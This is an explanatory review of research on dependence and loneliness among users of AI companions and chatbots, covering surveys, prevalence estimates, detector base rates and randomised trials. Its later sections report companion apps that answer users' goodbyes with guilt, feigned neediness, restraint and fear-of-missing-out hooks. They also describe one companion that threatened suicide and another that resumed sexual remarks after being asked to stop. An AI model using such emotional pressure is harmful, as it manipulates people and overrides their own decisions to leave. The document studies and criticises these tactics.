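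*Living with AI Companions* (2026), a study of Character.AI users, uses a seven-item Chatbot Intensity Scale. Users report how long they chat each day and how many chatbots they could discuss private matters with. They also rate statements, including ones about chatbots being part of their daily routine, being proud to use them, and being sorry if the chatbots disappeared. These items mostly measure time, habit and fondness, so a contented heavy user would score high. The item closest to measuring dependence is about feeling out of touch after not using the chatbots for a while.

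Neither questionnaire covers failed attempts to cut down. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, which Yankouskaya and colleagues describe, does include loss of control and withdrawal because its developers adapted the criteria for gaming disorder. It would be more likely to detect compulsive use, but less suited to identifying someone who uses a companion calmly and lets it make their decisions.

Questionnaires also depend on users recognising their own dependency, and Yankouskaya and colleagues expect that many won't see it as a problem. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) compares young adults' own sense of being dependent with their answers to existing scales. Needing chatbots to be always available was one of the items related to that sense of dependence. Very few participants used chatbots for companionship, so the result may not apply to people who do.

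### How many users are affected

The best-known estimate comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which reports that about 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages show "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT". Gizmodo calculated that 0.15% of weekly users is about 1.2 million people.

OpenAI wrote a guide to distinguish healthy engagement from worrying patterns, such as an exclusive attachment at the expense of real-world relationships, wellbeing or obligations. It says it reviews such definitions with outside experts. OpenAI then estimated how often signs of these patterns appeared in real ChatGPT use. This estimate is therefore closer to a measure of possible dependence than the word "attachment" suggests.

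OpenAI called this an initial analysis that might change materially, because small differences in method have large effects when cases are so rare. It did not publish the error rates of its detection system, and it does not appear to have released a newer figure.

Sharma and colleagues used Claude models to rate about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. Emotional attachment appeared in about 1 in 1,200 conversations, and reliance and dependency in about 1 in 2,500, according to The Decoder. These appear to be the rates for severe cases. In the study, severe attachment means that the user's identity has become bound up with the AI, as in "I don't know who I am without you".

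The dependency figure includes people who need Claude for everyday tasks, so it covers more than emotional dependence. The ratings are also approximate. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, and moderate and severe are one level apart.

These estimates can't be compared directly. OpenAI counted people in a week, whereas Sharma and colleagues counted conversations, so one person could appear many times. Nguyen and colleagues counted entire chat histories on companion apps and accepted much weaker signs, so their 63.2% and OpenAI's 0.15% can both be accurate. The two low figures come from general assistants, which people use for many other purposes; about 40% of the Claude conversations were about software development. Dependence is presumably more common among users of companion apps, but neither figure shows by how much.

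### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose an operator has 100,000 users, of whom 150 (0.15%) are dependent. It runs a detector that flags 90% of dependent users (90% sensitivity) and does not flag 99% of the other users (99% specificity).

- Of the 150 dependent users, it flags 135 and misses 15.
- Of the 99,850 other users, it wrongly flags 1%, or about 999.
- Of the roughly 1,134 alarms, 135 are right, which is about 12%.

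The same calculation as a formula is:

share of alarms that are right = (0.90 × 0.0015) ÷ (0.90 × 0.0015 + 0.01 × 0.9985) ≈ 0.12

With 800 million weekly users, this detector would flag about 9 million people a week, and about 8 million of them would not be dependent. Most alarms are false because users who are not dependent far outnumber those who are.

On a product where one user in ten was dependent, 91% of the same detector's alarms would be right. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, one message in five was a real case, and at that rate the figure would be 96%. The researchers chose this mix to compare behaviours fairly, and they warn that the results don't show how precise the detectors would be in ordinary use. In the full set of chats, only about 1 message in 800 claimed that the AI was irreplaceable.

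False alarms can distort prevalence estimates too. The detector in the example would flag 1.1% of users, more than seven times the share who are dependent. If OpenAI's 0.15% is the share of users its system flagged, most of them could be false alarms even with a specificity of 99.9%. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

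### What an alarm can justify

An operator can reduce false flags by checking again before it acts. If it ran a second, independent check with the same accuracy on everyone the first had flagged, 92% of the people flagged twice would be dependent, but the two checks together would miss 19% of dependent users.

The second check is unlikely to be independent if it uses the same detector. Someone who writes affectionately this week will probably do so next week and set off another false alarm. Different evidence, such as a user's own account of trying to stop, would help more. Signals that accumulate over time are also difficult to interpret. OpenAI has described work on recognising risks that become clear only over time, but that work covered self-harm and harm to others, not dependence.

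Nguyen and colleagues recommend responding to recurring combinations of behaviours, and requiring stronger evidence for more intrusive responses. If a user keeps asking a companion to judge their relationship, the companion could first ask what they think, or offer several interpretations instead of one. Either response would delay a user who isn't becoming dependent by only a few seconds.

If the detector in the example were instead used to restrict access or contact a third party, seven out of eight people affected would not be dependent, and some would lose support that was doing them good. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that automated detection alone should not justify high-stakes intervention. Missed cases also matter, and they matter far more when someone's life may be at risk.

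Even accurate detection intrudes on privacy, because the operator must analyse intimate conversations to find the users at risk. A list of the most dependent users could also help a company sell them things. Nguyen and colleagues therefore want operators to collect as little data as possible, give users control, and avoid turning signs of dependence into lasting profiles or using them to increase engagement.

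Some safeguards don't require an operator to decide who is dependent. For example, OpenAI trains ChatGPT to encourage human contact when a user says they prefer talking to it over real people. ChatGPT is responding to what the user just wrote, and the reply does little harm if the user was joking.

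## What experiments show about loneliness and dependence

Counting dependent or lonely users cannot show whether an AI companion made them that way. If heavy users are lonelier than other people, the companion may have made them lonelier, but lonely people may also be more likely to seek one out, which researchers call selection. A companion could also be easing its users' loneliness while they remain lonelier than other people.

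Randomised trials can help separate these explanations. Researchers randomly assign people to use a chatbot or not, or to use different versions of one. The groups should therefore start out alike, so a later difference between them probably comes from the chatbot.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

The best-known trial is a joint project of the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people using ChatGPT for four weeks and collected more than 300,000 messages. According to OpenAI, the researchers registered their plan in advance and wanted to find out how particular features and kinds of use affect people.

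Each participant got one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three types of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended), making nine groups. Fang and colleagues used participants' own reports to measure loneliness, social contact with real people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use.

Neither the mode nor the type of conversation had a significant effect. An earlier version of the paper's abstract reported that voice chatbots at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, that this advantage faded with heavy use, and that personal topics slightly increased loneliness. The current abstract makes none of these claims, so people who still cite the trial as evidence for or against voice are relying on an outdated summary.

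The trial can't show whether using ChatGPT is better or worse than not using it, because everyone used it. If four weeks of chatting had made all nine groups lonelier by the same amount, comparisons between them would still have shown no difference. Participants also used it little, averaging just over five minutes a day. Even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day, compared with the 120 that Character.AI's chief executive reported for its users.

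Fang and colleagues found that people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. Those who trusted it more and found it more socially attractive also tended to be more dependent on it. According to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*, Fang was wary of people concluding from this that more use necessarily does harm.

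### Why heavier use does not prove harm

Participants in this trial were randomly assigned a mode and a type of conversation, but they chose how long to chat. Heavy and light users may therefore have differed in other ways.

Suppose a chatbot has no effect on anyone's loneliness. Half of its users are having a bad month, score 50 on a 100-point loneliness scale, and chat for ten minutes a day. The other half are having an ordinary month, score 30, and chat for two minutes a day. The heavier users are 20 points lonelier, but taking the chatbot away would change nobody's score.

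Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which removes some of this problem but works less well for events during the trial. For example, someone whose relationship ends in the second week could have an ordinary starting score, chat more in the third week and finish lonelier, which would look the same in the data as harm from the chatbot.

None of this shows that heavy use is safe. To measure its effect, researchers would have to randomly assign how much people use a companion, for example by limiting some to five minutes a day and asking others to chat for an hour.

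Surveys that follow the same people over time can at least show which change came first. The psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed about 2,000 adults four times over 12 months, according to the newsletter selfctrl. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* reports that people who felt emotionally isolated later used chatbots more for company, and that people who used them more felt more isolated four months later. Feeling less socially connected, a more stable trait, also predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not predict a significant loss of connection.

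This is better evidence that lonelier people turn to chatbots more (selection) than that chatbots make people lonelier (harm). Selection holds whatever their reasons for turning to chatbots, but something other than the chatbot could explain their later isolation. A failing marriage, for instance, might lead someone to start using a chatbot and leave them isolated a few months later.

### Relief after a conversation

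Companions get their best results in experiments that measure loneliness just before and after a chat. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) asked people recruited online to spend 15 minutes on one of several activities. Some talked to an upbeat chatbot called Jessie, which ran on a version of GPT-3. Others talked to the same chatbot but believed it was a person. The scores below are on a 100-point scale.

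| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatting with an AI they believed was human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Chatting with another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Loneliness fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation after a chat with the AI, and by about as much after a chat with another person. The small drop after watching YouTube could have been due to chance. De Freitas and colleagues excluded about half of the 601 people they recruited, mostly for misunderstanding a question about the survey, but the results held when they included everyone.

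The human conversation was a text chat with a stranger doing the same paid task, so it set a modest standard. A chatbot that does as well as this stranger for 15 minutes may still do much less than a friend would.

Another of their experiments suggests that feeling heard may help explain why people felt better. The 1,381 participants were each given one of three chatbots, all built on GPT-4. After 15 minutes, loneliness had fallen by 8.7 points with a caring companion and by 2.1 points with a businesslike assistant, but it did not fall with a chatbot that could only do arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar. Participants gave the companion 71 out of 100 for making them feel heard, compared with 25 for the assistant and 12 for the limited chatbot.

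In the researchers' analysis, feeling heard explained more of the relief than how competent the chatbot seemed. The experiment randomly assigned people to chatbots but did not randomize how heard they felt, so its evidence that the caring companion worked better is stronger than its evidence for why.

De Freitas and colleagues also ran a week-long experiment in which 314 people chatted with a chatbot for 15 minutes every day and 362 people only answered a short daily survey. Average loneliness fell from 36.6 before a chat to 30.7 after it, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. It fell after the chat on all seven days, and on four of them the chatbot group was significantly less lonely after chatting than the survey group.

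The relief did not seem to build up from day to day. Loneliness fell by about 0.9 points a day in the chatbot group and by 1.4 points a day in the survey group. The researchers suggest that people may have found the daily check-ins themselves caring. The journal version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), describes the reductions as momentary.

People in the survey group had no chatbot, but they also became less lonely after a week of surveys. This is a reason for caution about projects that report only a drop in loneliness. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) mentions one such project, a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported feeling less lonely.

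### Making the same model warmer or colder

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether a chatbot that tries harder to form a relationship produces more attachment. They used a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that shifts a model's internal activity towards or away from a trait:

new activity = original activity + λ × steering vector

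The researchers used a steering vector to make five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, with doses (λ, or lambda) from −1 to +1. At −1, the model was cold and formal. At +1, it joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have lived experiences and confided in the user. A steering vector is harder than written instructions for users to override by asking the model to behave differently.

They then asked 2,028 British adults to chat with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional topics or British politics, and to use a model that either could or could not see their earlier chats. The table compares the warmer versions (λ above 0) with the colder ones (λ below 0), in points on a 100-point scale.

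| What participants reported | Warmer versions compared with colder |
|---|---|
| The AI was engaging | +7.4 |
| The AI was likeable | +5.4 |
| The AI was helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Relying on it | +2.7 |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

The warmer versions were 11 points more engaging in the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Over the same month, people felt less understood by every version, and their sadness at the end of conversations grew by about 1.9 points a week, slightly faster with the warmer ones. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a gap between liking, which in addiction research means the pleasure something gives, and wanting, which means the drive to get more of it.

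About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that giving people a warmer version instead of a colder one would cause one extra person in every 23 to develop this pattern, or one in every 11 if they also discussed emotional topics instead of politics.

The researchers call the pattern a signal of dependency formation, but it falls well short of dependence. It is based only on how people's ratings changed over four weeks, so someone who found the chats slightly duller each week and was a little sadder to see them end could fit it without ever using the AI compulsively or neglecting a friend. Much of the growth in sadness also came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access and some sadness would be normal.

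Warmth made no detectable difference to wellbeing. The estimated effect on emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) from −0.05 to 0.05. For social health, which combined loneliness and social connectedness, it was 0.04, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10. These narrow ranges make a large average benefit or harm from a month of extra warmth unlikely.

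People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. To see whether the emotional chats had caused harm, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 people in a separate study who had talked to the AI only once. The emotional group had about the same emotional health as these people, and the politics group had better emotional health. People were not randomly assigned between the two studies, so the comparison is tentative, but it suggests that the gap arose more because discussing politics helped than because discussing emotional topics did harm.

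Two other results suggest that more human-like companions are not always riskier. Attachment peaked at moderate warmth, around λ = 0.5, and the warmest version put people off. The median model released in 2025 was at about 0.28 on this scale, so companies could have increased attachment by making such models somewhat warmer. Access to earlier chats had little effect on attachment, even though participants clearly noticed it. A month of short conversations may be too little for shared history to matter as it would after a year.

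### Comparisons with ordinary life

To learn whether people would be better off without a chatbot, researchers need a group that carries on as before. Fréget, Reshef and Senik ran by far the largest trial with such a group (*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, 2026). They registered it two days before it began in January 2026 (AEA RCT Registry, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, 2026).

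The trial included 12,365 French adults. For 28 days, half were asked to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice, while the rest continued as usual. By the end, the AI group was lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood than the control group. According to Osmonbekov, they also ate more dinners alone and spent less time in person with friends and family, although they rated their AI conversations as pleasant.

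This is the strongest evidence so far that personal conversations with an AI can make people lonelier. Selection cannot easily explain the result, because participants were randomly assigned to have these conversations. The dinners also make it harder to attribute the result to a change in how people filled in a loneliness scale.

The cause of the harm is less clear. Fréget told Osmonbekov that an AI conversation might reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving someone less inclined to go out or call a friend. But a daily instruction to talk about one's personal life could itself encourage rumination, and writing a diary might have had the same effect. The trial also enrolled people who had not sought out an AI companion. People who choose one may benefit more from it or be more vulnerable to it.

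In a smaller trial at the University of British Columbia, 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot worked no better than the journal, according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*.

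The chatbot did improve students' mood, and it expressed more empathy than the human partners did. But UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that students were more likely to return empathy to a person. Li, one of the researchers, suggested that people also need the chance to give support. A simpler explanation is that the student pairs had met briefly in person, according to the science news site PsyPost, and that a fellow student can become a friend. The students were also not especially lonely at the start, which left less room for either kind of partner to reduce their loneliness.

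Trials of companions in particular have been smaller or harder to interpret. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 183 people either talked to a companion chatbot or played word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days. The study found no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. But with about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.4 standard deviations or more, twice the relief De Freitas and colleagues measured after each chat.

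In the most favourable long-term result, people who used Replika were less lonely than a control group after one, three and five months, PsyPost reports. The Replika users followed a plan that included regularly sharing their emotional state, having deep conversations and completing psychological assessments, while the control group had access to counselling and health education. This suggests that a structured programme built around a companion can help some people for months. It is weaker evidence of how Replika affects people who use it however they like.

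The French and Replika results do not necessarily conflict, because the French study tested unstructured conversations among adults in general, while the Replika study tested a planned programme with its own exercises. Until someone runs a large trial of ordinary use on a companion app, the French result is the better guide to how a month of regular personal chats affects the average adult, though it is a poor guide to how a year on Replika affects someone who is housebound.

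### How comfort and harm can occur together

A companion can relieve loneliness every evening and still increase it overall, because the relief and the cost are on different timescales.

Tom, an invented user, usually has a loneliness score of 40 on a 100-point scale. Each evening he talks to a companion and feels 6 points less lonely for an hour, which averages a little under 0.4 points over his 16 waking hours. After a few months, he sees friends one time fewer each week, and his usual loneliness has risen to 41. Even with the hour of relief each evening, he is now about 0.6 points lonelier on average than before he started using the companion.

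An experiment that tested Tom before and after a chat would not detect this. His score would now fall from 41 to 35 instead of from 40 to 34, so the companion would seem as effective as before. If a survey measured only his general loneliness, it would leave out the comfort, which is real and may be what he values.

The relief could also encourage dependence. If the companion reliably makes Tom feel better, he has a reason to open it whenever he is lonely. Kirk and colleagues found that people who were sadder when conversations ended were also more interested in future AI companionship. This is a correlation, but it is consistent with relief encouraging dependence.

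Tom's loss comes entirely from the friends he no longer sees. A user with nobody to see cannot lose company this way, and might keep the whole benefit. So if displacement is the main cause of harm, companions should harm people with active social lives most, whereas if rumination is the main cause, isolated people should be at risk too. Researchers could test this by comparing the effects on people who had more company at the start of a trial with the effects on those who had less.

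### What a better trial would need

The large randomised trials lasted four weeks, which is long enough for people to change how often they socialise but probably too short for many friendships to lapse. A trial of dependence should last at least six months. It should also take place on companion apps and include people who already use them heavily, since most participants so far have been ordinary adults chatting for a few minutes a day.

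Such a trial would need a group that does not use a companion. Telling people to carry on as usual may no longer achieve this, because many already talk to chatbots. Researchers could instead pay some current users to stop, or put new users on a waiting list. Another group that talks to people or keeps a diary would help show whether any effect comes from the AI or from discussing one's feelings every day.

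Researchers should also study what happens when people stop using a companion. Halfway through the study, they could ask a random half of the companion users to stop for two weeks. They should count failed attempts to stop as a sign of dependence, but not missing the companion for a few days. If people start seeing their friends again during the break, the companion was probably replacing time with them. Participants who rely on the companion in a crisis would need other support and the right to resume at any time.

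A cheaper way to measure dependence is to ask people how much they would have to be paid to give up AI for a week, a question Fréget and colleagues included in their analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026). The answers need careful interpretation, because a high price could reflect attachment to a companion or reliance on a tool for writing reports.

Researchers should measure human contact by counting shared meals, visits and calls, not just by asking people whether they feel connected. They should ask about loneliness at random times of day as well as after a chat, when the companion's effect is strongest.

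Finally, the trial must be large, because serious harm to a few people may barely change the average. Suppose that 1% of people become dependent without some feature and 2% with it. Researchers would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that doubling. Fréget and colleagues had around 6,000 in each, so a trial of that size is feasible.

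## Emotional pressure to keep users talking

Most trials of companions provide little information about how conversations end. Operators can influence the ending through whether the companion accepts a goodbye or makes it harder to leave.

If a user writes that it is late and she is going to bed, the companion could reply, "I enjoyed this, good night." This is warm because it expresses pleasure in her company and accepts her decision. If the companion instead replied, "You're leaving already?", it would be asking her to justify going and hinting that she is letting someone down.

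Emotional pressure is an attempt to change a user's decision by making that decision feel worse, for instance through guilt, worry or the fear of missing something, without giving a good reason to reconsider. Saying "You asked me to remind you about your tablets" also delays a user who is leaving, but it gives her a good reason, because she asked for the reminder. Emotional pressure does not have to be hidden, unlike manipulation as Susser and colleagues define it.

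One way to tell warmth from pressure in a companion's last message is to check whether the user can close the app without leaving a question unanswered. They can after "Good night", but not after "You're leaving already?"

Whether a phrase puts pressure on the user can depend on context as well as wording. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable chatbot behaviour, counts "I'm always here for you" as an engagement hook, alongside cliffhangers and guilt. Yet *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) recommends almost the same phrase: "Enjoy your time with friends! I'll be here when you get back." Much of the difference arises because *EUDAIMONIA* is for assistants and makes an allowance for users who ask for a companion. The phrase is warm as an answer to "good night", but it would be closer to pressure if the user had just said that she wanted to delete the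 app.

### How companion apps answer a goodbye

The main evidence on emotional pressure comes from De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They first checked whether users say goodbye at all, since many people just close an app. They searched three sets of conversations for 60 common farewell phrases. These appeared in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot (an older chatbot), 11.5% of 20,810 with Flourish (a wellbeing companion), and 11.8% of those in the researchers' own week-long loneliness experiment.

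In long conversations, the share rose above half. Some of this increase may be an artefact, because the researchers searched whole conversations, and longer ones have more places for a word like "bye" to appear.

The researchers then audited six popular companion apps by sending 200 goodbyes to each. The paper's abstract calls these 1,200 "real farewells", but the users were simulated. In each conversation, GPT-4o wrote the user's side of four exchanges, then the researchers sent a goodbye from a fixed list, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the app's reply. Two of the researchers read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six types, with almost perfect agreement.

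The share of manipulative replies was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish had none. The paper's main figure, 37.4%, is the average for the first five apps, and including Flourish would lower it to 31.2%. An early version gave 43% for all six. Leaving out Flourish can't explain the drop from 43% to 37.4%, because removing an app with no manipulative replies raises the average. The newest version's closing discussion still describes the share as "nearly half", which its own counts don't support.

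These rates are for new users, since each conversation started fresh and lasted only four exchanges. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chatted with randomly chosen popular characters, so differences between apps may partly reflect which characters were chosen. Some goodbyes were also ambiguous. In a role-play, "It's time for me to head out" could mean that the user's character is leaving the room, and a reply in which the companion grabs the user's arm could continue the story.

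The audit also can't show whether anyone at these companies wanted such replies, which can emerge from training on engagement without anyone planning them. Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without pressuring them to stay. It belongs to a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time, but one app isn't enough to show that its business model is the reason.

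### What the replies did to people

De Freitas and colleagues tested the tactics in three preregistered experiments with American adults. The abstract gives the total as 3,300 people, although the final samples add up to 3,458.

In the first experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4, then sent one of three goodbyes as instructed. The companion replied with either an ordinary farewell or one of five manipulative messages modelled on those in the audit. Participants could then end the chat or stay for up to ten more minutes. The table shows what they did on average and how common each tactic was among the manipulative replies in the audit. The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

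| Tactic | Reply in the experiment | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent after the reply | Seconds spent after the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary farewell) | "Goodbye and take care. I hope you have a calm and peaceful day" | – | 0.23 | 16 |
| Fear of missing out | "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 15.5% | 3.60 | 98 |
| Restraint | Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going." | 13.4% | 1.59 | 63 |
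| Pressure to respond | "You're just going to leave? I didn't even get an answer!" | 19.8% | 1.46 | 55 |
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?", followed by a complaint that the two had only begun to get acquainted | 34.2% | 0.98 | 43 |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21.1% | 0.93 | 42 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Not tested | 3.2% | – | – |

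All five tactics kept people in the chat significantly longer than the ordinary farewell did. The widely quoted increase of "up to 14 times" is for the number of messages after the fear-of-missing-out hook. The average rose from 0.23 to 3.60, an increase of about 14 times the original figure. The hook added, on average, between three and four short messages and 82 seconds to the chat.

Many of the extra messages were further attempts to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people wrote back after a manipulative reply. In about 75%, people repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they replied politely. One participant reassured the chatbot, "You have been more than enough."

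The manipulative replies leave the user something to answer, whereas the ordinary farewell closes the conversation. The experiment had no group that received an unemotional question, such as whether to save the chat. Some of the effect may therefore come from the habit of answering whoever spoke last rather than from emotional pressure, though an operator can exploit that habit too.

### Curiosity, anger and enjoyment

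Participants also rated how they felt when they read the reply. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the fear-of-missing-out hook. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages and words after each of the five tactics, but not why they stayed longer. This is consistent with short, irritated replies such as "Are you threatening me?" Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the increases.

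The second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared the fear-of-missing-out hook with an ordinary farewell after either 5 or 15 minutes of chat. The hook kept people talking longer, and it worked about equally well after both durations. It raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while expected enjoyment of the extra conversation stayed at about 57.

Curiosity probably accounts for less of the effect than the paper's summary suggests. In the second experiment, the curiosity ratings explained only 6 or 7 extra seconds and about 0.3 of a message, a small part of what the same hook had added in the first. Ratings made after the chat may miss some of the curiosity people felt at the time. Every reply to this hook that the researchers coded expressed curiosity, often by asking what the "one more thing" was, though asking is also the polite response.

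People can resist the tactics if they notice them. Harvard VPAL's later summary of the research, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), reports that curiosity had less effect on people who perceived an intention to manipulate them. But De Freitas told Karpas in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (2026) that people are poor at detecting manipulation that plays on their fear of missing out.

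The third experiment supports the same conclusion. De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people a single goodbye and an invented app's reply, then asked for ratings out of 100. Intention to quit the app averaged 46 after a neutral reply, 74 after restraint, 70 after emotional neglect and 60 after pressure to respond. The averages for premature exit (48) and the fear-of-missing-out hook (43) did not differ significantly from the neutral reply.

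Participants also rated how liable the company should be for the message. The average rating was 58 after the neutral reply and 76 after both restraint and emotional neglect. Premature exit raised it to 66. The hook's average of 64 was not significantly higher than the neutral reply's.

These people imagined their reactions to one line of text, so the results don't show that anyone would quit. They do suggest that operators can't rely on customers to drive out the worst tactics. "I need you" kept people the shortest time of the five and put many of them off, so a company would lose little by dropping it. The fear-of-missing-out message kept people longest and drew no more objection than a neutral goodbye.

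### Companions that appear to need care

"I need you" may have had little effect because participants had known the chatbot for only 15 minutes. De Freitas and colleagues note that guilt usually depends on an existing close relationship. Someone who has talked to a companion every night for a year may find the same plea much harder to refuse.

Emotional pressure can start with the companion writing that it is anxious and asking for reassurance. The user gives it, which takes little effort and feels kind. After many such requests, the companion's happiness seems to depend on the user's attention, so an evening away feels like neglecting it. In a 2026 working paper quoted in HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*, De Freitas writes that users meet companions as "figures who appear to require" care as well as provide it.

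Much simpler machines can have this effect. The Tamagotchi, a toy released in 1996, showed a digital creature that died if its owner neglected it. Owners grew attached to it even though they knew it wasn't alive. The sociologist Sherry Turkle, whom Karpas quotes, said that such objects push our "evolutionary buttons". Knox and colleagues describe an experiment in which a small robot objected fearfully to being switched off. Participants left it on more often than a robot that didn't object, and many said they felt compassion for it.

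*Too human and not human enough* (Laestadius, 2022) found the same sense of duty among Replika users. In 582 Reddit posts related to mental health from 2017 to 2021, users felt that their companion had needs and emotions they must attend to. The posts predate ChatGPT, so this kind of dependence did not begin with today's more fluent models.

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) gives more recent examples, from interviews with 16 young adults about romances with AI companions that had lasted from one month to two years. Thirteen also shared parts of their chats. One woman's companion kept asking her in the mornings whether she really loved it, and never accepted her answer. A man who had opened a conversation to complain about his work mentioned that he was tired of studying. His companion asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he ended up asking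 it about its worries.

Another woman's companion would "block" her during arguments, and she had to win it back. This quickly used up her free messages for the day, and she then had to pay for more. Her account doesn't show that the operator planned the quarrels, but the operator made money from them.

Apparent neediness can be harmless when the user wants it. Knox and colleagues allow an exception for AI pets, which are meant to be looked after, provided that the benefits outweigh the harms. They would also allow one where designers sincerely believe that their system deserves moral protection. But that belief would justify investigating the system's welfare, and would be a poor reason to have it plead with users to keep talking. In other cases, they want companions to avoid expressing fear or suffering, and to reassure a worried user by saying, for example, "I don't experience distress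 when offline".

### Stories, requests and emergencies

A plea to stay isn't always emotional pressure. Suppose a user and a companion are writing a story about a lighthouse keeper, and the keeper's wife begs him not to sail. The user asked for the scene, and the plea is addressed to the keeper. But if the user types "I have to sleep now" and the wife clings to the keeper's arm, the plea bears on the user's own decision to leave. The companion should then drop the role. If it's unclear whether a goodbye comes from the user or a character, the companion can ask once.

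Chen and Hiniker report a harder case, in which a participant's companion was a user-made character based on a mentally ill character from a book she didn't know. It became possessive, told her to change her dress before a party and threatened to kill itself when she tried to break up with it. The threat frightened her so much that she is scared to try another companion. It may have been faithful to the book, but that doesn't excuse a product that sends it to someone who is trying to end a relationship rather than write a scene.

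Some users ask for a clingy partner, and Knox and colleagues point out that Character.AI has offered a character named "possessive boyfriend". They distinguish what people want now from what they want on reflection, as when a smoker who hopes to quit asks for a cigarette. Not every request for a jealous partner involves that conflict. An adult may simply enjoy the drama, in which case a playful "Don't go!" is part of what they asked for.

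A user's request for a clingy companion covers only the character's manner, so the companion should let the user go if they say goodbye a second time. The user must also be able to withdraw the request. Chen and Hiniker describe a woman who told her companion to stop making sexual remarks; it apologised and then began again. A companion that stays clingy after the user has had enough would have the same fault. The request also doesn't entitle the company to resist when the user cancels a subscription, because the user asked only for a character who hates goodbyes.

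An emergency can justify delaying a user's exit even if the user never asked for this. Suppose a man writes for an hour about wanting to die, then types, "Thanks for everything. Goodbye." A companion that just wishes him good night has failed him. It should say that it is concerned for his safety, ask whether he is in danger, and give him a way to reach a crisis line or someone he trusts. It can tell him openly that it is doing this to protect him. If it has misunderstood him, the delay takes only a few seconds of his time.

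The wording matters even here, because "Don't leave me, I need you" might also delay him but would give a desperate man someone else to feel guilty about. The concern also has to be based on something in the conversation. A companion that asked "Are you sure you're all right to go?" after every goodbye would be using safety as a pretext to keep people talking.

### Whether a few more messages matter

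Emotional pressure takes up little of a user's time. The most effective hook added 82 seconds in the experiment. If it worked equally well every night for a year, that would add up to about eight hours, less than many people spend on their phones in a week. A single "You're leaving already?" is a small annoyance, and if lost time were the only harm, emotional pressure would hardly deserve attention.

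However, participants varied widely in how long they stayed. After the restraint message, they stayed for 63 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 125 seconds. Since nobody can stay for less than zero seconds, a spread that wide means most people left quickly while a few stayed much longer. The experiment doesn't show who those few were, or whether they were lonelier than the rest.

The harm also depends on what the user is trying to do. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants decided to delete her companion after an exam because she no longer needed its support. Its farewell made her think, "Maybe I shouldn't delete the app." Another visited her boyfriend's city and received notifications asking why she was with a person instead of the companion. A plea that delays someone's bedtime by a minute could lead them to pay months of subscription fees if they were trying to cancel, or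 take away time with a partner if they were visiting one.

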